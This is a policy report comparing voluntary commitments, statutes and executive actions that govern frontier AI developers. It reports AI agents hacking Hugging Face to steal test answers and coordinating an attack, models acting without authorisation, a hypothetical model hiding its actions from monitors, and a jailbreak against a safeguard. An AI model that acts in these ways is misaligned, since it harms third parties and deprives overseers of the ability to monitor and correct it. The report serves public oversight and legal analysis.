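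These decisions cost the companies sales, so they count as restraint. They are harder to credit to a promise, because a company that feared lawsuits or an angry government would have done the same. There is no clear public case of a developer abandoning a frontier model because its own framework required it.

Internal warnings have a mixed record too. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored employees' security concerns months before its models broke into Hugging Face. Executives had wanted faster testing, which went ahead without suitable security checks. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had already resigned publicly in February. A resignation can embarrass a company, but it also removes someone who might have objected to the next decision.

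### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed a two-page accord at the White House. The document has two names, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general.

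*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. A company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and ensures they do not break into other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor checks it again. A committee of independent directors then receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

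The monitoring applies during training as well as deployment, which makes the accord broader than the White House commitments of 2023. The accord had no dates until December, when the companies agreed to the following deadlines with a White House task force, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

| What each company agreed to do | By the end of |
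|---|---|
| Set up a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models | December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | December 2026 |
| Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | December 2026 |
| Adopt its own minimum standards for those controls | January 2027 |
| Try to convene the independent board committee | January 2027 |

The companies must hire auditors by a set date, but the audits have no deadline. Each company picks its own auditor and writes its own minimum standards, so two companies could both pass while accepting very different risks. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody has announced a penalty for breaking it. LaCasse notes in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that the consequences of missing a deadline are unknown. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, and neither did any Chinese developer.

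The accord leaves open the possibility of making these steps law later. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called it "a start". *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days to advise on how the government should handle AI.

### The Paris Call

Six weeks later, on 9 November, President Macron of France hosted the signing of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six governments and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but leaves out one of the companies, Sakana AI of Japan. The declaration was open to new signatures, which explains the additions but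 not the omission.

The developers promised to disclose their models' abilities, limits and known risks. They also promised mechanisms to shut a model down, "including during training and internal use". Few earlier commitments mention internal use, although OpenAI and Anthropic now use their most capable models internally for months. Governments, developers and researchers agreed to share information about serious incidents, and the governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers.

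Much of the rest is qualified. Developers will support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", but the text doesn't specify who decides when that is. The signatories also commit to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, which adds nothing in a country without such standards.

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the declaration sets no shared limits on risk and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks it is too weak. The United States took part in the discussions through Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent but did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta.

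A month later, several developers, including Google this time, signed the ten Dumfries House Principles, which grew out of a meeting with King Charles III. The developers promised AI that is "safe, honest and transparent by design" and stays under human control. LaCasse writes that it is unclear how binding the principles are. They are similar in content to what many of the same people signed at Asilomar almost ten years earlier.

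### Speed against enforcement

The best argument for voluntary commitments is that companies can make them quickly. The White House accord went from signatures to deadlines in about two months, while Congress had still not passed a general law on frontier AI. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological progress had made an earlier congressional report on AI obsolete. When a test reveals something unexpected, a company can revise its safety framework in a week, which is faster than a legislature can change a law.

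Developers also know their models better than anyone else. Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the accord balanced regulation with the freedom needed to innovate, including in safety. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the accord "in many ways a positive step", though one that leaves questions open.

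Developers' expertise is a good reason to let them design the tests, but not to let them judge the results. Britain's AI Security Institute has already examined advanced models and found some acting without authorisation, although Trump said outsiders would find such complex models very hard to examine.

Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university as Narayanan, objected to putting "so much faith in self-policing" after the recent hacking incidents. The timing supports Jia, since the incidents happened even though, as Rugaber and colleagues point out, the companies had already adopted or promised some of the measures in the accord. Wheeler, in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, stresses that somebody must make sure that developers' decisions serve the public interest. A company's own directors owe most of their duties to its shareholders.

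The newest promises do well on the first of the four conditions for an effective rule, because they cover training and internal use, which the rules of the 2010s did not. On paper, they also commit the companies to real changes in conduct. They do badly on outside checks, because the auditors work for the companies, and worst on consequences for a breach. The promises have led the companies to test and disclose more than they otherwise would have, but the companies have tended to loosen the promises that could have stopped them from building a model.

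Promises can also gain legal force. An American company that publicly misdescribes its safety practices may be deceiving consumers, which the Federal Trade Commission can punish. Legislators have borrowed from the companies' documents, so the law now requires some developers to publish the kind of safety framework that Anthropic wrote voluntarily in 2023.

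## Which statutes bind the developers of the most capable models today?

In Europe and the United States, four statutes now deal specifically with frontier developers: the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and an Illinois law of July 2026. They require companies to assess dangers, write down how they will handle them, and report to a regulator or the public. None of them requires a company to get permission before it trains, uses or releases a model.

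| | EU AI Act | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | August 2025 for models, August 2026 for fines on their developers | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Threshold for the strictest duties | More than 10^25 FLOP | More than 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in yearly revenue | Same as California | Same as California |
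| Deadline for reporting the gravest incidents | 2 to 15 days, under a voluntary code | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is more | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
| Who enforces it | European Commission | State attorney general | State attorney general and a new office in the financial regulator | State attorney general and the emergency management agency |

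### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

Most of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. A separate chapter covers any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. The company must document how it built the model, explain the model's abilities and limits to businesses that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data.

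The Act imposes stricter duties on developers of models that pose a "systemic risk". It presumes that a model does so if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and the European Commission can add a model trained with less compute if it is unusually capable or widely used. Developers must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and reduce the risks they find. They must also protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

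A code of practice from July 2025 fills in the details. Signing is voluntary, but a company that follows the code can use it to show that it complies with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Signatories promise to write a safety framework and to send the Commission's AI Office a report on each systemic-risk model by the time they release it. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

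These deadlines matter because the Act is vague. LawAI points out that the Act defines a "serious incident" only for AI systems, meaning set-ups that people can use, and not for the models inside them. A company that has not signed the code could therefore dispute what it has to report.

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act to delay some of its rules. The amendment moved the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products such as toys from August 2027 to August 2028. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns against reading this as a postponement of the whole law. Companies had complained that the technical standards they needed in order to comply did not yet exist, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

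The amendment left the duties for general-purpose models unchanged. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from a developer, test its model, order the developer to reduce a risk, take the model off the European market and impose fines. The amendment also gave the AI Office a larger role in enforcing the Act, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes. No fine against a frontier developer under these rules is publicly known.

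### Research and internal use under the AI Act

The Act excludes systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research, but this seldom helps a company that intends to sell the result. Such a company can rely instead on a broader exclusion, which covers research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market, no matter who does the work or how dangerous it is. The only exception is testing in real-world conditions, such as a trial with members of the public.

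Some duties begin earlier. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the compute threshold, which it usually knows before the training run ends. Signatories of the code also promise to assess risks throughout a model's life, at points they choose in advance, such as when training reaches a given amount of compute. But a company that never intends to release a model in Europe can argue that neither duty applies to it.

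Whether the Act covers internal use is less certain. According to its preamble, the duties for models do not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A model that writes the code and training data for a company's next product may well be essential for providing it, so a court could decide that the duties apply, but no court is known to have considered the question. The Commission would also find it hard to investigate a model that runs only in American data centres and has no European users.

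### California's SB 53

SB 53 covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), which reproduces the statute, shows that later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. Most of the duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, must also have exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

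A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company decides that a model's abilities have become dangerous, how it responds, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects unreleased weights. When the developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about these risks, although the statute excuses those that were reasonable and made in good faith.

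SB 53 doesn't specify what limits a company should set in its safety framework, so a weak framework is enough to comply. A company can also weaken a strong framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law was already in force when Anthropic dropped its promise not to train more capable models without adequate safety measures, and it did not forbid the change.

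Much of the law therefore requires what the large companies already claimed to do, as Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* observes. The requirement still helps, because a company that ignores its own framework now risks a fine as well as embarrassment, and a competitor can no longer go without one. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three state laws by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. But the pace of change is a weak reason to let companies choose how much risk is acceptable, since the number of deaths a society will tolerate does not change with each new model.

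Developers' duty to follow their own frameworks led to an early dispute. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without the safeguards its framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were required only for models that could also act independently for long periods. Only the attorney general can sue to enforce SB 53, and no such lawsuit is publicly known.

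### What SB 53 requires for internal use

SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a company that only uses a model itself does not have to publish a report on it. But a large frontier developer's framework must cover internal use. It must describe how the developer reviews the risks before deciding to use a frontier model "extensively internally", and how it manages the risk that the model will get around the controls on it. Carnegie Endowment (2025) links the second requirement to growing concern about AI systems that evade oversight.

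Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are confidential, and the office must limit access to staff who need to know.

These duties leave the company a lot of discretion. The statute doesn't define "extensively". The company does the assessment and writes the summary itself, and the office has no power under SB 53 to inspect the model or order the company to stop using it. A risk also counts as catastrophic only if it is a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or a model that escapes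 control. A company could reasonably conclude that a model likely to break into a few small firms poses no catastrophic risk.

SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but mainly those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may tell the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger, and a contract that forbids this is unlawful. An engineer who trains models and notices the same danger would often have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report a breach of the law but not those who report only a danger.

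### The incident that did not count

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face tested SB 53 within seven months of the law taking effect. OpenAI's agents were trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. About 1,200 of them found a message board where agents were coordinating, and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

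The statute recognises only four kinds of critical safety incident:

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights that causes death or injury
- harm that results from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to escape controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

Nobody died or was hurt at Hugging Face, so only the item on deception might have applied. It excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it, but a test of hacking skill isn't obviously designed to do that. The company could still argue that its agents had not deceived anyone at OpenAI, or that the risk of a catastrophe had not materially increased.

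Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed SB 1047, an earlier bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. That bill would have counted it as a reportable incident if a model acted on its own in ways no user had requested and this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. It would also have barred developers from using a model, except for training and evaluation, if the model posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Wiener is defending his own bill, and even its definition would have left OpenAI room to argue about the risk. But OpenAI would have found it much harder to argue that an attack by 700 agents on another company's servers was not worth reporting.

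The omission is serious because SB 53 is meant to produce evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as its lead writer, describes the law as a bargain in which the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and officials can check what the companies tell them. In the Hugging Face case, the law did not require OpenAI to tell officials anything. The report accordingly lists better reporting of serious incidents among the things California still has to arrange. One of its writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, but this recommendation would place greater demands on both companies.

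### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. The March 2026 amendment brought it close to California's law, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definitions of a frontier model, a catastrophic risk and a critical safety incident, so it too might not cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face. Its reporting deadline is stricter: a developer has 72 hours once it has good reason to believe an incident has happened, whereas California allows 15 days from discovery. As in California, the developer sends a summary on internal use every three months, but New York's new AI office has to agree to any other schedule.

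From January 2027, large frontier developers will have to register to "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York, but they will not need approval. They must keep a current disclosure statement on file, which contains only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. The statement need not describe any model, and the Act gives the office no power to reject a company because its research is dangerous. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

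The New York office can also write rules that add reporting duties, such as requiring a company to report what it learned after an incident. This may prove to be the Act's most important power, because the office could use it to close gaps without waiting for the legislature.

Illinois went further than either state. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires every large frontier developer to hire an outside auditor once a year from 2028. According to Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, no other American jurisdiction requires this. The auditor must have access to everything it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The company must publish the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, with trade secrets and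 security details removed.

These guarantees of independence are stronger than those in the White House accord, but the audit is narrow. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law's section on frameworks and reports, and assesses its internal controls. It doesn't have to decide whether the models are safe or the framework is good. The developer still picks and pays the auditor, so an auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient, as accountants sometimes have been. The state is entitled only to the redacted report.

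The remaining Illinois duties largely copy New York's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the disclosure statement and whistleblower protections start in January 2027, a year before the frameworks and audits. The text sets no later start date for the duties to report incidents and summarise internal risks, so they appear to begin in 2027 too.

Other states may pass similar laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks and mentions bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. California will soon begin to designate and oversee independent organisations that verify AI risks, according to *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026). The state laws might not last, because the federal government has tried to override them.

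### Who escapes, and how much a breach costs

The compute thresholds correspond roughly to sums of money. A leading chip of 2024 did about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, so it would have needed about 70 million hours to perform 10^26 operations. At $2 an hour, that would cost about $140 million. The European threshold is a tenth of that, about $14 million, and newer chips make both cheaper. New York exempts academic research at its universities, while California and Illinois do not, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026). Few universities could pay for such a run, so the difference hardly matters.

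Efficient developers can stay below the thresholds. DeepSeek's V3 model, which impressed the industry at the end of 2024, was trained with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, or about a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. The European Commission can designate such a model anyway, but the American states cannot without changing their definitions. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to that state's definitions every year, starting by January 2027.

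The revenue test misses a different kind of company, one that could train a very capable model while it had almost no revenue. Safe Superintelligence, which Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI in 2024, raised billions of dollars and announced that its first product would be superintelligence itself. Under SB 53, a company like this would have to report critical incidents and respect whistleblowers' rights, but it would not need a framework or have to tell the state about internal use. It would not be fined for failing to report an incident, because the fines in SB 53 apply only to large frontier developers. New York's law has the same gap, and so does the penalty clause that the Illinois General Assembly drafted.

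The American fines are trivial for the large companies. At annualised revenue of about $50 billion, OpenAI takes in $1 million roughly every 11 minutes. The European maximum of 3% would be $1.5 billion on the same revenue. A company may obey the state laws anyway, because a public lawsuit by an attorney general would worry its customers and investors, but the same pressure already supported its voluntary promises. Only the EU can fine a company enough to change its decision about a profitable model, or order it to withdraw the model.

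### China and South Korea

China regulates AI mostly when it reaches the public. Rules in force since August 2023 require anyone who offers a generative AI service that could influence public opinion to pass a security assessment and file details with the authorities, which in practice covers nearly every public chatbot. A national technical standard lists 31 risks, many of them political. Developers are expected to prepare at least 2,000 test questions, and the model has to answer at least 90% of a sample acceptably. By March 2025, 346 services had completed the filing. Officials can delay or refuse a filing, so the system works much like a licence for release.

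The same rules exempt companies and research institutes that develop generative AI without offering it to the Chinese public. A developer can therefore train a model and use it internally without filing anything.

Separate Chinese rules on research ethics, in force since December 2023, cover research itself, at companies as well as universities. An ethics committee must review sensitive projects before they begin. Outside experts must then review a few kinds of project a second time, including the development of algorithms that can mobilise public opinion and of highly autonomous decision systems for settings with safety or health risks. On paper, this comes closer to prior approval of AI research than anything in the American or European statutes. But the developer's own committee usually does the first review, and it is hard to tell from outside China how often anyone has stopped a project.

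South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Developers of systems trained with at least 10^26 FLOP must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life cycle, prepare for accidents and send the results to the science ministry. The life cycle includes development, so developers must also review how they built the system. But the Act applies to businesses that provide AI to others, so it does not cover pure research or a model that its developer keeps to itself. The largest fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

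### What lawsuits can and cannot do

In an essay in The Capitol Forum, Zephyr Teachout argues that AI companies' requests for a special legal regime distract from the law that already binds them. She gives examples of lawsuits that achieved more than regulators had. Liability made cars safer, and patients who sued over missing warnings forced drug companies to disclose risks that officials had overlooked. She also prefers many enforcers to one, because a company can capture a single federal agency more easily than 50 attorneys general and every injured person with a lawyer. She would add safety laws to existing law rather than replace it.

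The new state laws leave existing liability law in place. SB 53 expressly preserves every existing duty and remedy. New York and Illinois do not let victims sue for a breach of the new statutes, but victims can still sue under the older law. The safety frameworks that companies publish may even help them. To win a negligence case, a victim has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care, and a company that broke its own safety rules will find it hard to claim that it was careful.

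General law can also cost developers more than any frontier statute. Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times California's maximum fine for one violation of its frontier statute. The case concerned the company's acquisition of millions of pirated books for training data. The judge had ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use.

The usual objection to relying on courts is that they act after the harm. A judge can in principle forbid something that is about to cause serious injury, but the person asking needs evidence, and outsiders know little about unreleased models. Courts also have trouble tracing the cause. Suppose a criminal uses several AI models, one of them with open weights, to write software that shuts down a hospital. The hospital would have to prove that a particular developer's carelessness caused the shutdown. The developer would blame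 the criminal, a defence the RAISE Act expressly preserves. The developer's records might settle the matter, but it would have none for an open-weight model running on the criminal's own computer.

This objection is strong when others misuse a model but much weaker when the developer's own agents do the damage. OpenAI confirmed that its agents broke into Hugging Face, so the source of that attack is known. Criminal law is less useful here, because the main American hacking statute punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without permission, and no OpenAI employee is known to have intended the break-in.

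Under product liability, a victim would not have to prove carelessness, but American courts have not settled whether software counts as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother's product liability claim proceed against Character.AI, whose chatbot her 14-year-old son had used before his suicide. The parties settled in January 2026, so no higher court ruled on it. A new EU directive treats software as a product from 9 December 2026. It also lets a court presume that a defect caused the harm when the link is likely but the technology is too complex for the victim to prove it. But the directive covers only products that a company has put on the market or into service, and American product liability likewise depends on a sale or other supply. Consumer protection law covers only dealings with consumers, so someone harmed by a model in internal use would have to rely mainly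 on negligence law.

Ramzanali and Lenhart object to relying on old laws for a different reason. They compare it to the shortcuts programmers take to meet a deadline, which make every later change harder. Governments keep stretching statutes written for other industries, and the result becomes less and less coherent. Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create an expert agency that would require safety testing. Such an agency could be captured, as Teachout warns, but its main job would be to examine models before they hurt anyone, which lawsuits cannot do.

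### One model, from training to release

The table covers a hypothetical American company with revenue of $20 billion and offices in all three states. In January 2028 it starts training a model using 3 × 10^26 FLOP. From April to September its staff use the model to write code and run experiments for its successor. In October the company releases the model worldwide, including in Europe and South Korea. The table assumes that the laws don't change before then and that the company has signed the European code.

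| Law | Training, January to March | Internal use, April to September | Release, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notify the Commission that the model will pass the threshold | Probably nothing under the Act itself; continue risk assessments under the code | Document and test the model, publish a summary of the training data, report to the AI Office |
| California | Have a published framework and follow it | Review the risks as the framework describes; send about two confidential summaries | Publish a report with summaries of the risk assessments |
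| New York | The same, with a disclosure statement on file | The same as California | The same as California |
| Illinois | The same as New York, with a yearly outside audit | The same as California | The same as California, in a form that computers can read |
| South Korea | Nothing yet | Nothing yet | Assess and reduce risks over the whole life cycle, report to the ministry |
| China | Nothing, since the work is elsewhere | Nothing | Security assessment and filing, but only if it offers the model to the Chinese public |
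| American general law | Copyright and privacy law for the data | Liability for harm to outsiders | Product liability and consumer protection as well |

At the end of September, the European Commission knows that the model exists and roughly how much compute it took. Three state agencies each have about two summaries that the company wrote. An auditor may have checked whether the company follows its framework. The public may have read the framework but may not know that the model exists. No outsiders have tested the model unless the company invited them.

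Now suppose the staff discover in July that the model has been hiding its actions from the programs that monitor it. If this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe, the company has 72 hours to tell New York and Illinois and 15 days to tell California. The company is the first to judge whether it does, and has an obvious reason to decide the risk is small. Even if it reports the incident, none of these statutes requires it to stop using the model unless its own framework does, and it could rewrite the framework.

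The next model may be nearly finished by October, so when the public reads the first report, the company's staff may already be working with a more capable successor that the public knows nothing about. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, describes SB 27, a California bill that addresses this directly. State Senator Josh Becker introduced it on 7 December 2026. It would make developers wait before using a new model for AI research and limit the share of their compute that they spend on such research. Mowshowitz supports the bill but expects very good objections to its main provisions.

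## How much control does the US government have without a statute?

No American statute on frontier AI lets an official stop a release. But in June 2026 the federal government used an export law to force Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide, and OpenAI limited the launch of another model at the government's request.

### Two executive orders

An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. It can direct how they use the powers Congress has given them but cannot give them new ones, and the next president can revoke it.

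On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed the main early order on AI, the White House's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023). It relied on the Defense Production Act, which Hegseth later threatened to use against Anthropic. Developers had to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 FLOP, how they protected the weights and what their safety tests found. They did not need permission, but they had to start reporting during training.

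Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, according to *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. TechTarget reports that he signed an order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI that same month. In May 2025 the Commerce Department dropped a Biden rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models.

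The administration became more cautious after Anthropic announced in April 2026 how good its Mythos model was at hacking. The White House invited AI executives to the signing of a new order in late May, then abruptly postponed it. Trump signed a nearly identical text on 2 June (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*).

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how well models can hack and a voluntary framework for developers. The head of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses the classified process to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". Under the voluntary framework, a developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered, and can give the government access for up to 30 days before sending the model to other trusted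 partners, which the developer and the government choose together. Nothing in this part of the order authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

The NYU center considers the new measuring process a firmer basis for reviewing models than Biden's order. A test of ability catches efficient models that stay below a compute threshold. But this test covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon might not qualify. The test is also classified, so outsiders cannot judge it.

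### Eighteen days in June

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to suspend access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours.

The two sides disagreed about how dangerous Fable was. Sacks, a former White House AI czar who still advises Trump, said that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, that made a cyber weapon usable. The partner was reportedly Amazon, an investor in Anthropic. According to Sacks, the government asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company refused. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes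 a narrow trick, essentially asking the model to read certain code and fix its flaws. It says the trick revealed a few minor, already known weaknesses that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find.

Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, but its account was specific enough for experts to check. The government published no evidence. According to Free Press Journal, Anthropic said when Fable returned that government researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, concern about the original safeguards was a weak reason for withdrawing the model.

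While Fable was offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its upcoming release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. On 26 June OpenAI gave about 20 companies access to GPT-5.6. The government had approved each of them, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI put it more mildly, writing that it had "shared" its partners' participation with the government, and added that such a process should not "become the long-term default".

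Also on 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and for its own foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). A second letter, on 30 June, removed the licence requirement for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day, though Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the peace between the company and the administration "a fragile truce".

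OpenAI got its "green light" on 7 July, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and released GPT-5.6 to the public two days later. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and said OpenAI had made many changes during the talks.

### How an export law reached a chatbot

The Commerce Department needed no new law because it combined several existing powers:

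1. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department require licences for exports.
2. Under the department's regulations, the requirement extends to releasing controlled technology to foreign nationals inside the United States, which lawyers call a deemed export.
3. The department can impose a licence requirement on a single company with a private "is informed" letter. The letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new rule normally requires.
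4. Exporting without a required licence is illegal, and a person who does so wilfully can go to prison for up to 20 years.

The department had often sent such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented because it covered every foreign national.

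*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) finds the legal basis plausible on its face. Model weights are clearly technology, so sending them to a foreigner could be an export. But Anthropic's customers never receive the weights, only answers to their questions. Rozenshtein suggests that dangerous answers might themselves count as technology if they contained information someone needs to build a hacking tool. That would justify blocking those answers, but it would justify banning all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters did not work.

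Bloomberg published the letter the day after Rozenshtein's article appeared, and the letter's wording made the government's case look weaker. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the department restricted people from all countries by citing a rule about military intelligence users from only a few, such as Russia and China. The department had also said in 2016 that just having potential access to technology does not count as a release, and it had treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules.

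The government's best reply is to point to distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this. But programmers can also, with much effort, reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, and the deemed-export rule exempts that version. The House of Representatives evidently doubted that the law covered remote use, because it passed a bill in January 2026 to add such coverage.

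On 23 June, a legal technology company sued over the directive. The government dropped the licence requirement a week later, and there is no publicly known ruling on whether using a chatbot is an export.

### Is this licensing?

When Trump signed the June order, Dean Ball argued that its voluntary programme was really a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". By 26 June, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he considered the point proved. Adam Conner makes the same argument from the political left in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Conner accepts that no single step created a licence, but thinks the export controls served as an implicit threat to every other developer.

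Comparing the two cases with the approval of a new drug is a way to test this.

| | New drug | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs consent? | Anyone who wants to sell one | One company, after release | One company, before release |
| Who decides? | The FDA | The commerce secretary | White House offices and cabinet members |
| By what standard? | Published rules on safety and effectiveness | None given in the letter | None published |
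| What appeal is there? | Within the FDA, then the courts | Within the Commerce Department, and the courts on narrow grounds | None, because there was no formal decision |
| How long did or does it take? | Usually 6 to 12 months | 18 days | 13 days from the limited launch to the full one |

Both companies needed the government's consent in practice, so Ball and Conner are right about the effect. At a House hearing in July, a congressman asked Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models", according to S&P Global (2026). His answer removed much of the remaining doubt, because a programme is hardly voluntary when the official who runs export controls describes what may happen to companies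 that stay out.

But this system is less predictable than ordinary licensing. An applicant for a drug licence knows what evidence to submit. Anthropic spent weeks before the launch testing Fable's safeguards with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private specialists, and the US government still ordered it to cut off access. Kessler said the bureau had not sent the letter to other departments for review because the law did not require it. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result "the worst version" of licensing because it was arbitrary and came after customers had begun to rely on the model.

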